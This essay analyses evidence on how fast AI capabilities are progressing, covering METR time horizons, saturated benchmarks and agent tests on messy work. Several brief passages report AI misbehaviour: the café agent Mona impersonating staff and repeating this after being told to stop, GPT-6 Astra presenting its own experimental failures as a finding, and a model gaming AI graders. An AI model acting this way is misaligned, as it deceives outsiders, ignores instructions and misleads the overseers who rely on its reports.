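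Some errors in the level are much larger. Naam compares the 80% horizons that people infer from the index with the length of tasks that AI completes at that success rate inside OpenAI, and finds that they differ by a factor of about 33. If the gap is constant, it delays the forecast by five doublings, or 2.3 years at Greenblatt's pace. Naam believes the gap is growing. If so, progress on real work is also slower than the index implies, and adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecast.

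### Why one model cannot reveal a stall

In METR's January figures, GPT-5 has a time horizon of 214 minutes, with a 95% interval from 117 to 480 minutes. That range covers about two doublings, or almost a year of progress at 170 days per doubling.

A complete stall could therefore go unnoticed for months. A 170-day trend predicts a horizon of about 450 minutes six months after GPT-5's release, but a model only as capable as GPT-5 would still be compatible with that prediction.

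A few months of data on the 80% horizon can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon in late 2025, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* described as about the same as older models. A forecaster who cared about reliability could have concluded that progress had stopped. But Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview, measured a few months later, at 4 hours.

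Measurements that suggest fast progress are just as noisy. Opus 4.6's estimated 12-hour horizon was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but the confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher, wrote on Twitter that when METR calls a measurement extremely noisy, it means it. Timothy Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

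### A jump or a steeper slope

Two forecasters can accept every measurement and still disagree about the next few years, because one sees a one-time jump where the other sees a steeper slope. Going from 25 minutes in August 2025 to Mythos Preview's 4 hours took a little over three doublings in about eight months. A 170-day pace would have produced about one and a half. (METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so part of the gain may not be real.)

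The month-long task is 5.4 doublings away from a 4-hour horizon. If Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and the 170-day pace then resumed, models would reach that length in autumn 2028, ten months sooner than in Greenblatt's extrapolation. If horizons have instead been doubling every 75 days and continue to, models would reach it in spring 2027. The forecasters agree about everything that has happened so far, but their dates are almost a year and a half apart.

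The dispute began over 2024 and 2025. The one-time jump that Greenblatt thought possible came with o3, which OpenAI had trained with much more reinforcement learning than its earlier models. Gains from reinforcement learning can reasonably be expected to slow, because companies could multiply their spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget. Greenblatt also suspected that each increase might bring less improvement, and that pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, was already giving weaker returns.

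The longer record favours a lasting change of slope. METR's 89-day figure includes models released well after o3. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and the rate since then has stayed at around 14 or 15 points a year. A single jump in April 2025 wouldn't produce that pattern. But Epoch AI's test for acceleration isn't conclusive either because, as Epoch AI points out, it looks for a single break between two constant rates, while a real acceleration might be gradual.

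Part of the speedup could also come from how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task equally harder for AI. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best 50% horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Almost all of that rise was within the easier range, so a trend line that starts in 2023 probably overstates how fast AI will cross the longer ranges. Fithian's result explains less of the gains in 2025 and 2026, when the best horizons were already past 30 minutes.

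When Mythos Preview appeared, Wiblin thought it might be a single jump from a very large training run. In May 2026, Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about rapid AI progress, argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview was not far off the trend on Epoch's index, whatever METR's chart suggested. New evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to test scores for unreleased models.

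They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The unreleased models matter most for telling a single jump from a faster trend, because the ones that followed Mythos Preview do not fit one step up at that model and an unchanged pace otherwise. Someone who looked only at public models could argue for that reading, as the blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

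This is good evidence that Anthropic's slope has changed, but weaker evidence about the whole field. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, which can't continue once a company leads. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

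Measuring more models will settle the question, but not quickly. If horizons double every 100 days rather than every 170, the difference after six months is only three quarters of a doubling, well within the error on a single model's measurement. After a year the difference is one and a half doublings, which measurements of several successive models should show.

### Growth that speeds up as horizons lengthen

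The doubling time has been constant so far, or at least since any change of slope. Some forecasters expect it to shrink as horizons lengthen, which would bend the line on METR's chart upward. They call this *superexponential* growth.

Someone who can do a task that takes a day may lack the skills for a project of several months, such as planning, keeping track of what has been tried and noticing that the whole approach is wrong. A project of several years calls for much the same skills, so someone who can run the shorter project can probably run the longer one. If AI models acquire those skills, their horizons could go from months to years with little further improvement.

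The effect on dates can be large. Suppose the first doubling takes 170 days and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for *n* doublings is then

$$T_n = 170 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^n}{1 - 0.9}$$

The 8.6 doublings to a month-long task take 2.8 years instead of 4.0. The total never exceeds 1,700 days, however large *n* becomes, so the horizon would pass every finite length by spring 2030. In practice, time horizons would stop being a useful measure, because length alone would no longer make a task harder for a model. Greenblatt expects that to happen at some horizon beyond one month at 80% reliability.

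He doubts that the bend will come much before then. By August 2025 horizons had doubled many times and a plain exponential still fitted well, so he saw little reason to prefer a more complicated curve. He also thinks people need the full set of general skills only once tasks take a few months, and that AI will acquire those skills at longer task lengths than people do. He gave a 10% or 15% chance that superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast as his 170-day trend before models can do month-long tasks. He reported that Kokotajlo gave about 35%. This was one of his two main disagreements with Kokotajlo, and it concerns the scenarios in which full automation comes soonest.

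We can't tell from past data which of them is right. METR compared several curves for models up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. That counts against a strong bend in those years, but a mild one would be almost impossible to see, since in the example above the first three doublings take only seven weeks less than they would at a constant pace. METR has the same difficulty with curves that eventually level off. Their early part also looks exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where growth would stop.

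Growth could also speed up because AI does more of the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this feedback loop into three steps. More capable models do more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's speedup, so Davidson considerably raised his estimate of the first step.

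Davidson made a strong update towards earlier automation of AI research, but only a moderate one towards the view that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and extra AI labour may achieve little without it. He argues that a twofold speedup rules out the strongest versions of that objection, but a shortage of computing power could still arrive later. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and wasn't confident in this conclusion.

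### When the tasks run out

METR can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks, because the successes and failures together determine where the fitted curve falls. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 100, so the data give only a lower limit. Opus 4.6 already solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which is why its interval extended to 66 hours. Mythos Preview reached the 16-hour limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. In June 2026 METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said these were not robust either.

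From then on, a flat chart was not evidence of a slowdown. If the next three models had each doubled the true horizon, the chart might still have shown a cluster of points around 16 hours. Such a cluster is about as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, so it should not change the forecast. A gap in the chart is even less informative, because METR measures only some models. In May it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3 as recent models without a measured horizon.

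Marcus replies that the same tasks still leave plenty of room to measure progress if the required success rate is 80% or 95%. He is right that the 80% horizon, at 4 hours for Mythos Preview, was still well below the limit. But using a higher success rate only partly solves the problem, because METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same curve, and when a model fails few long tasks, the shape of that curve is uncertain.

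Forecasters have also tried to estimate horizons from index scores. Naam describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that uses Anthropic's internal index to estimate horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. Such estimates assume that the relation between scores and horizons found in models METR could still measure also holds for models it couldn't.

The better remedy is to add harder tasks, as METR did in November 2026. It included some that take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

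## Agent tests on messy work: the stalled and mixed results

Time horizons are mostly measured on software tasks that a program can check. Much of the evidence for slow progress comes from *messy tasks*, which have unclear goals, slow feedback and no automatic check. Researchers have had agents run shops, do freelance jobs and sort through a company's files, and the early results were mostly poor. Some scores have since risen quickly, while others have barely moved or fallen.

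### Operating a computer

OSWorld tests whether agents can do basic jobs on a real computer, such as finding a folder or updating a spreadsheet. A typical skilled non-expert completes about 70% of the tasks. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 when the best agent scored 38%, forecast a score of 65% by mid-2025. In mid-July a review on the forum LessWrong, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), found that the best score was 45.2%, a gain of 7 points rather than the forecast 27. The reviewer speculated that if everything in the scenario took twice as long, self-improving AI would arrive in 2029 instead of 2027. One of the scenario's co-authors replied that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August. The co-author agreed that the result should move timelines slightly later, but thought a few early data points couldn't support much more than that.

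By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of the test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for the model. If the best score had kept rising at its April to July 2025 pace, it would have reached only about 67% by then. Some of the extra gain may come from the corrections. A commenter on the LessWrong review had warned that the original test used fixed answers for websites that change, which might keep any agent from scoring much above 70%. Even so, agents reached the forecast level less than a year late, and a forecaster who doubled every remaining interval in the scenario because of this one miss would have overreacted.

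Scores on OSWorld 2.0 can't be compared with those on the original OSWorld because it is a separate test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on 2.0, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40. Plotting these scores after Fable 5's 85% on the original test would show a false decline. For the offline tasks in the newer OSWorld 2.1, scored with partial credit, Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* lists Astra at 79.5%, about 7 points above its 2.0 score, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 89.3%.

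### Running a business

Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of businesses, built Vending-Bench 2 to simulate a whole job. The agent gets $500 and a vending machine, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. Wiblin reports that models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. Andon Labs thinks a good human player could make over $60,000.

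How close that is to human performance depends on whether progress is measured in dollars or in doublings. In a year, the models covered 15% of the distance from $1,000 to $60,000 in dollars, but more than half of it in doublings. If the balance keeps growing by $9,000 a year, AI will match the human player in about 2032. If it keeps growing tenfold a year, that will happen in spring 2027.

In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi relays the most recent result, Andon Labs' finding that Fable 5.2 did poorly in November 2026. It placed small orders without bulk discounts, paid 40% more for its stock, and suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were tests of its behaviour. But a lower balance doesn't necessarily mean the model is less capable. Wiblin notes that some recent models earn less because their makers have trained them to avoid the cutthroat tactics that do best on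 this test. More thinking doesn't reliably help. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at high effort, not at maximum effort.

Andon Labs has also let agents manage two real businesses. Its café in Stockholm has an AI manager called Mona, which hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for outdoor seating with a floor plan it had made up. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and when told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. On some days it missed the ordering deadline and the café had no food or coffee. By the time Wiblin described the café in July 2026, it had sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

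An agent called Luna runs a shop in San Francisco. It handles day-to-day operations fairly well but barely considers long-term strategy. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

Neither business has a clear human benchmark. Wiblin thinks most new cafés run by people also close within a few years, and a new business often loses money at first. The agents might do worse than an ordinary owner, but a few months of accounts from two businesses can't show by how much. If the shops became profitable and competed with human managers, Wiblin would take it as a big sign that AI was close to doing entire jobs.

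The AI Village gives groups of models real-world projects, such as raising money or organising an event. Over one to two years, the models raised $2,000 for charity, drew 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, sold $200 of merchandise and gained 98 newsletter subscribers. The AI Village has no overall score and no human team for comparison. Its models, tasks and technical set-up have also changed, so we can't infer a rate of progress from its record. Wiblin says earlier models forgot what they were doing and needed people to rescue them, while current ones mostly spend too long planning.

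### Freelance and office work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) has a clearer scoring rule. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika 2025) introduced the test, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%.

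Less than eight months later, Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave an earlier figure of 16.1%.) Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%. In November, thezvi described Fable 5.2's result as another large and important gain.

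Part of the rise to 15.8% probably came from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety now gives each model a stronger scaffold, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticises the work until it accepts the result or the budget runs out. The budget is $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. If the 2025 agents would also have done better under these conditions, their low scores understated what they could do, and the rise since then overstates how fast agents have improved.

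AA-Briefcase, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, covers about a month of office work in fields such as product management. Agents have to sort through thousands of disorganised files and balance the demands of several people. When the benchmark launched in mid-2026, Fable 5 scored highest but completed everything in a task only about 3% of the time.

Later results use a scale that only compares models with one another, so they don't show whether more tasks now get finished. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* gives Fable 5.1 a rating of 1662 and Astra 1562. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 100-point lead means judges should prefer Fable 5.1's work about 64% of the time. In November, thezvi reported that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 still rated above the newer Fable 5.2.

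Scores on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks, rose much faster. Professionals from 44 occupations, each with at least 14 years of experience, designed the tasks, and judges compare the AI's answer with a human professional's. Wiblin reports that the best models beat the professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, the chance that judges would prefer the professional's answer to Fable 5's was below 5%.

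However, people graded the original answers, while AI models graded the later ones. The Center for AI Safety tuned an AI judge to match human verdicts on older models, then tried it on RLI. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where human judges accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's where they accepted 8.3%, though it still ranked the models almost correctly. AI grading may therefore have made GDPval's gain look larger than it was. But Wiblin notes that less than a year earlier, AI graders also preferred the human answers, so he is confident that models improved a lot.

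Grades assigned by an AI may become less reliable as models learn to optimize for them. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. OpenAI has since built a harder internal version, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

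GDPval also uses well-specified tasks, and so does RLI to some extent. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks in both are so self-contained that even high scores wouldn't imply that any profession could be fully automated.

Epoch AI has tried models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that human employees would have to meet, but Epoch would have rejected their work or sent it back for revision on every task. When Hong tested six models, including their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the employee standard.

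Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try and staff had begun giving it that work. Removing such tasks keeps the test useful for finding what AI can't do. But if testers drop each task once AI masters it, the test will always show AI failing every task, however fast AI improves.

### How steady improvement can look like a stall

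Long tasks can hide progress because one mistake may ruin all the work. Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any error is fatal. If errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{whole task succeeds}) = p^n$$

In this table, the agent's error rate halves from each row to the next.

| Success per step | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
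| 92% | 43% | 0.02% | about 0% |
| 96% | 66% | 2% | about 0% |
| 98% | 82% | 13% | about 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.75% | 98% | 78% | 8% |

Suppose an agent's error rate per step halves every six months. Someone who tests it on 100-step tasks will see almost no progress for the first six months, then a rise from 2% to 61% over the next 18. Someone who uses 10-step tasks will think progress is levelling off during the same period. On 1,000-step tasks, the agent will seem useless for two years, even though it has improved at the same steady rate throughout.

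According to Wiblin, people suddenly became enthusiastic about coding agents in December 2025 because, as models improved, the chance of a mistake at each step had fallen far enough that handing over a well-specified programming task was quicker than doing it themselves. People experienced this as a breakthrough, but he isn't aware of any progress on the fundamental obstacles that sceptics had pointed to.

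The formula is too simple for real agents, which can notice and repair mistakes. It also predicts that agents will fail more often on longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on RLI stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. This suggests that success on many RLI projects depends more on whether the agent has a particular skill than on whether it can avoid errors over many steps. If so, the score may rise gradually as agents acquire more skills, and forecasters would have less reason to expect a sudden leap.

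### Scores near zero

RLI's first top score of 2.5% was six projects out of 240. Given sampling error alone, that agent's true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. In the Center for AI Safety's list, Gemini 3 Pro completed three projects, GPT-5.2 six, Manus 1.6 Max seven and Opus 4.6 ten. GPT-5.5 then completed 15, Opus 4.8 completed 20 and Fable 5 completed 38. A forecaster who had seen only the first four of these scores could easily have concluded that AI had stalled on remote work.

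A score near zero shows that AI can't do the work yet, but it is weak evidence about how soon it will. Suppose a test has 30 tasks of 100 steps each, one wrong step fails a task, and today's agents get 8% of steps wrong. The error rate halves every six months if progress is fast and every year if it is slow. In six months, the chance that an agent still completes no tasks is 60% if progress is fast and 91% if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is only about 2 to 3, so someone who thought fast and slow progress equally likely should still give fast progress about a 40% chance after seeing another zero.

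A grader who checked every step would learn much more from the same run. The agent should get about 120 of the 3,000 steps wrong if progress is fast and 170 if it is slow. If errors are independent, chance would rarely produce a difference that large. Mazeika dealt with the same problem by also rating agents against one another, which can detect improvement in work that no client would accept yet.

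Scores that have only recently risen from near zero are also hard to extrapolate. RLI's top score rose by about 13 points in eight months. At that rate, AI will take more than four years to complete every project. But the score also grew more than sixfold, and if it does so again over the next eight months, AI will complete every project by then. Neither forecast is very plausible, and these results alone aren't enough to choose a forecast between them.

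### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scores

Testers can give an agent partial credit or count only the tasks it gets entirely right. On a test of legal work in the *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the criteria on average, but it met all of a task's criteria only 16.9% of the time.

These two figures would result if each task had about 21 independent criteria and the model had a 92% chance of meeting each one. Raising that chance from 60% to 80% would lift the all-or-nothing score only from about zero to 1%. Going from 80% to 92% would lift it to 17%, and going from 92% to 96% would lift it to 42%. A forecaster tracking the share of criteria met could therefore see rapid progress while one tracking the all-or-nothing score saw almost none, and later the first could see little progress while the second saw a lot.

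Partial credit is usually better for measuring pace, because it can change while complete success is still rare. But it can also make the remaining work look smaller than it is, because models may meet the easy criteria first. A score of 65% on research tasks, for example, doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to automating research. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the models it was testing to so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

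For milestones that require AI to work without people, such as the full automation of AI research, all-or-nothing scores are more relevant. A draft that is 92% right can save a company time, but the company still needs an employee to correct it. Some errors also matter much more than others. In a later legal test that IBTimes UK describes, one invented citation reduces the whole submission's score to zero.

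### Whether the gap is closing

AI is clearly worse at messy tasks than at easily checked ones, such as code with a test suite. Whether that gap is shrinking matters a great deal for timelines. If messy tasks are only a year or two behind, a poor result today means a short delay, but if agents improve at them more slowly, the delay will grow. Wiblin considers this one of the most important open questions in forecasting AI's effects on society, and he argues that no existing test can answer it. The two kinds of work are so different that it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to get 20% better at one and 10% better at the other.

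Comparing GDPval with RLI shows the difficulty. On GDPval, the AI's success rate rose from about 40% to over 95%, or 2.4-fold. On RLI, it rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, or 6.3-fold. By that measure, AI improved faster on the harder and messier projects. But GDPval's failure rate fell from about 60% to under 5%, while RLI's fell only from 97.5% to 84.2%, so by failures AI improved far more on GDPval. (The change of graders makes even these figures only roughly comparable.)

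Time horizons can't serve as the common scale, because a project's length on RLI is a poor predictor of whether an agent will succeed. Researchers could instead compare how quickly AI goes from beginner to expert level in each field, but they would need human results at several skill levels, and most of these tests have one human comparison or none.

### What strong evidence of a stall would look like

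A flat score would be strong evidence of a stall only if it started in the middle of the range, perhaps between 30% and 70%, where improvement would be visible. Several new models from different companies would also have to score about the same over a year or more, on the same tasks and with human judges. Their scaffolds would have to be at least as good as those of earlier models, and their budgets at least as large. Partial credit should be flat too, since otherwise the models may be getting closer to success.

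On a 240-project test, a model with a true success rate of 40% would usually score within about 6 points of that rate. If the previous trend predicted 55% after a year and every new model still scored around 40%, chance would be a poor explanation for the gap. Similar results on other messy tests would strengthen the case that progress on such work had slowed. If scores on easily checked tasks kept rising meanwhile, the obstacle would be specific to messy work. If those scores also stopped rising, despite having room to improve, AI progress in general would probably have slowed.

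None of the current tests has produced this pattern. Vending-Bench's latest disappointing result comes from a single model, and RLI's score has risen several-fold. OSWorld 2.1's all-or-nothing score is in the right range, and thezvi reports that it rose only from 53% to 55% with Fable 5.2, while partial credit rose from 87% to 89%. But that compares just two models from one company. If Epoch keeps counting the tasks that AI learns to do, its work tasks could give clearer evidence over the next year, because their partial scores are well above the floor and below the ceiling.

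## Why results stall, and how the cause changes the update

Even a forecaster who is sure that progress has stalled must judge how long the stall will last, which depends on its cause. Suppose an agent fails to prepare a small company's tax return. The failure is evidence about the next ten years if today's models lack an ability that nobody knows how to build, but a programmer could fix the problem within a week if the agent's software never let it open the receipts. Forecasters have explained recent disappointments in both ways and several others, and more than one explanation can be right at once.

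### A missing capability

In June 2025, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known argument that models are missing a capability (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his show, using models to tidy transcripts, choose clips to post and help write essays. Such short language tasks should suit a language model, but he rated the models 5 out of 10 at them. His main complaint was that they never improved. A human editor notices what works, learns the host's taste and gets better over months, whereas a model starts every session with the same abilities. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong.

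Forecasters call the missing ability *continual learning*. Models have some of it within a session. After Patel has rewritten a few of a model's paragraphs, its next suggestions improve, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarises long sessions so that it can continue them. Patel found that the agent would often undo a hard-won improvement to his code because the summary had left out the reason for it.

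If Patel is right, models will keep doing better on tests without replacing many employees. He thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, AI would eventually have eliminated less than 25% of white-collar employment, no matter how much training data companies collected. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do his company's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He also expected the value of AI to jump once it could learn this way, because copies of a model could pool what each had learned. On this view, extending a trend line gives dates that are too early until AI can learn this way and too late once it can.

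Others named different obstacles. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on Patel's podcast in October 2025 that agents were "cognitively lacking" and that fixing their problems would take about a decade, as Coacci (2025) reported. Gary Marcus stressed unreliability. In a *New York Times* essay after GPT-5's release, he pointed out that the model still made things up and that critics had quickly caught it failing at simple maths and counting. Some of those failures came from questions designed to trip models up, so those failures are weak evidence of how models perform in ordinary work.

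Greenblatt replied to Patel that human and machine learning differ only in degree. People learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning could do the same, using a colleague's comments or the AI's own judgment of the outcome. AI is worse than people at judging its own work and needs many more examples, but it is improving at both. Greenblatt also doubted that an inability to learn on the job was what held agents back in most work. At the time, they couldn't match a programmer given three hours for a task, usually because they got confused or were bad at working as agents.

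An *AI 2027* co-author also replied, giving even odds that continual learning arrives by the end of 2028. If the chance were the same every year, Patel's 2032 date would imply only about 28% by the end of 2028. The co-author expects AI that can do all the coding to speed up research, so that an advance that feels seven years away comes much sooner. Patel finds this implausible, and in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) he asks how an automated researcher that can't learn as well as a child could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. Their forecasts differ by years because they disagree about whether AI needs continual learning before it can automate AI research.

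### Coding agents improved anyway

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, weeks after Karpathy's interview. Simon Willison's *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026) reports that coding agents then went from often working to mostly working, so he could use them every day without spending most of his time fixing their mistakes. In December, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer (quoted in *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*). By February he was saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Max Woolf, a programmer who had been sceptical of agents, reported that he tried and failed to break the new models with complex tasks that would have taken him months.

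Nobody had visibly solved continual learning in the meantime. Willison attributes the improvement to a year of reinforcement learning on code that companies could check automatically, and to better software around the models. The improvement is strong evidence against the view that agents would be useless for long programming tasks until someone solved continual learning.

Karpathy was wrong about how soon agents would transform programming, so forecasters should give his sense of the pace somewhat less weight. But that error is much weaker evidence about agents that could replace an employee. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Karpathy had been using "agent" to mean something like an employee or an intern. Karpathy's February remarks were about coding agents, and he attached "a number of asterisks" even to those. An agent that completes a well-specified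 program could still be ten years from doing an intern's job.

Enthusiasm is also an unreliable measure of usefulness. Over the Christmas holidays Willison had an agent write a version of one programming language, JavaScript, in another, Python. He later admitted that nobody needed a slow, buggy and insecure JavaScript, and he quietly retired several other projects from the same weeks. The fact that he still used coding agents daily in May is better evidence of their usefulness than his excitement in January.

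Patel's December post, published after Opus 4.5 came out but before most of the excitement about it, contains the sceptics' main answer. AI companies were paying for custom exercises to teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that if models were about to learn on the job, this training would be pointless, and if they weren't, human-level AI wasn't close. He described a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a particular kind of cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel replied that her lab prepares slides in its own way, and that every job includes many small tasks that change from day to day, so building a training programme for each would cost more than it saved.

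Patel also defended critics who move the goalposts. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that he had misunderstood what the work requires. That is a sensible inference, but someone who names a new obstacle each time AI gets past the last one will never have to shorten their timeline. Patel avoids this by making predictions that could be proved wrong. He expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. In July 2026 Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track for annualised revenue of over $200 billion by the end of the year. Revenue is growing years ahead of Patel's forecast, though AI is still far from doing all knowledge work.

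Continual learning may also arrive gradually. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that models can get much of the benefit by writing notes and reading them later, and expects this to become quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Newer models are better at ignoring irrelevant notes, though one recent model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up one about an apple. Patel also thought companies would release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, but that reaching human level could take another 5 to 10 years.

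### A weak training signal

Another explanation for poor results on messy tasks is that companies have no good way to train models for them. Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. A test suite can check a program in seconds, but a café owner may not know for months whether a new menu was a good idea. If this is the cause, models should improve quickly on tasks where success is easy to check and slowly on others, and they have.

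In his 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt ranks tasks by how easily they can be checked. The top level is software tasks that the AI can easily check for itself while it works, such as writing a replacement that behaves the same way as an existing program. The second level is tasks that a company can score during training but that the AI can't easily check on its own. The bottom level is tasks that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks the largest drop in performance by far is between the first and second levels, where the AI loses the ability to check itself.

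When checks are quick and easy to run, companies can use them to train an AI, and the AI can use them again while it works. When it writes a program, it can also write a set of tests, run the program, fix whatever fails and repeat until its budget runs out. One wrong step no longer ruins the task, because the next round of tests will probably catch it. This method works less well when a task needs a clever idea, or when the program has to be designed as a whole rather than improved piece by piece.

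Greenblatt estimated that by March 2026 the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas. That is about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, and he thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. He had expected a factor of about 4, so he was off by 2.3 doublings, or about nine months of progress if horizons double every four months. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, he thinks horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's. By his estimates, the same models' horizons are therefore 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on the AI companies' tasks.

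Models with these long horizons can be unreliable. Greenblatt put the 90% horizon on easily checked tasks at hours or days, so Marcus's complaint about reliability still applies even where AI is strongest.

Greenblatt's own trials show the difference that checking makes. He gave agents two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. After an hour or two of his guidance, they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. When he asked them to improve a piece of AI research that experts had already heavily optimised, they made a few days' to just over a week's progress, because they spent most of their time on small adjustments and were bad at finding promising ideas.

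Most AI research is not easily checked in Greenblatt's sense. Building an internal tool to a precise specification comes close, as does testing different prompts on a cheap benchmark. But many experiments need expensive computing time, and choosing or interpreting them takes judgment. He therefore expects AI that excels only at easily checked tasks to speed up research moderately before other parts of the work limit further gains.

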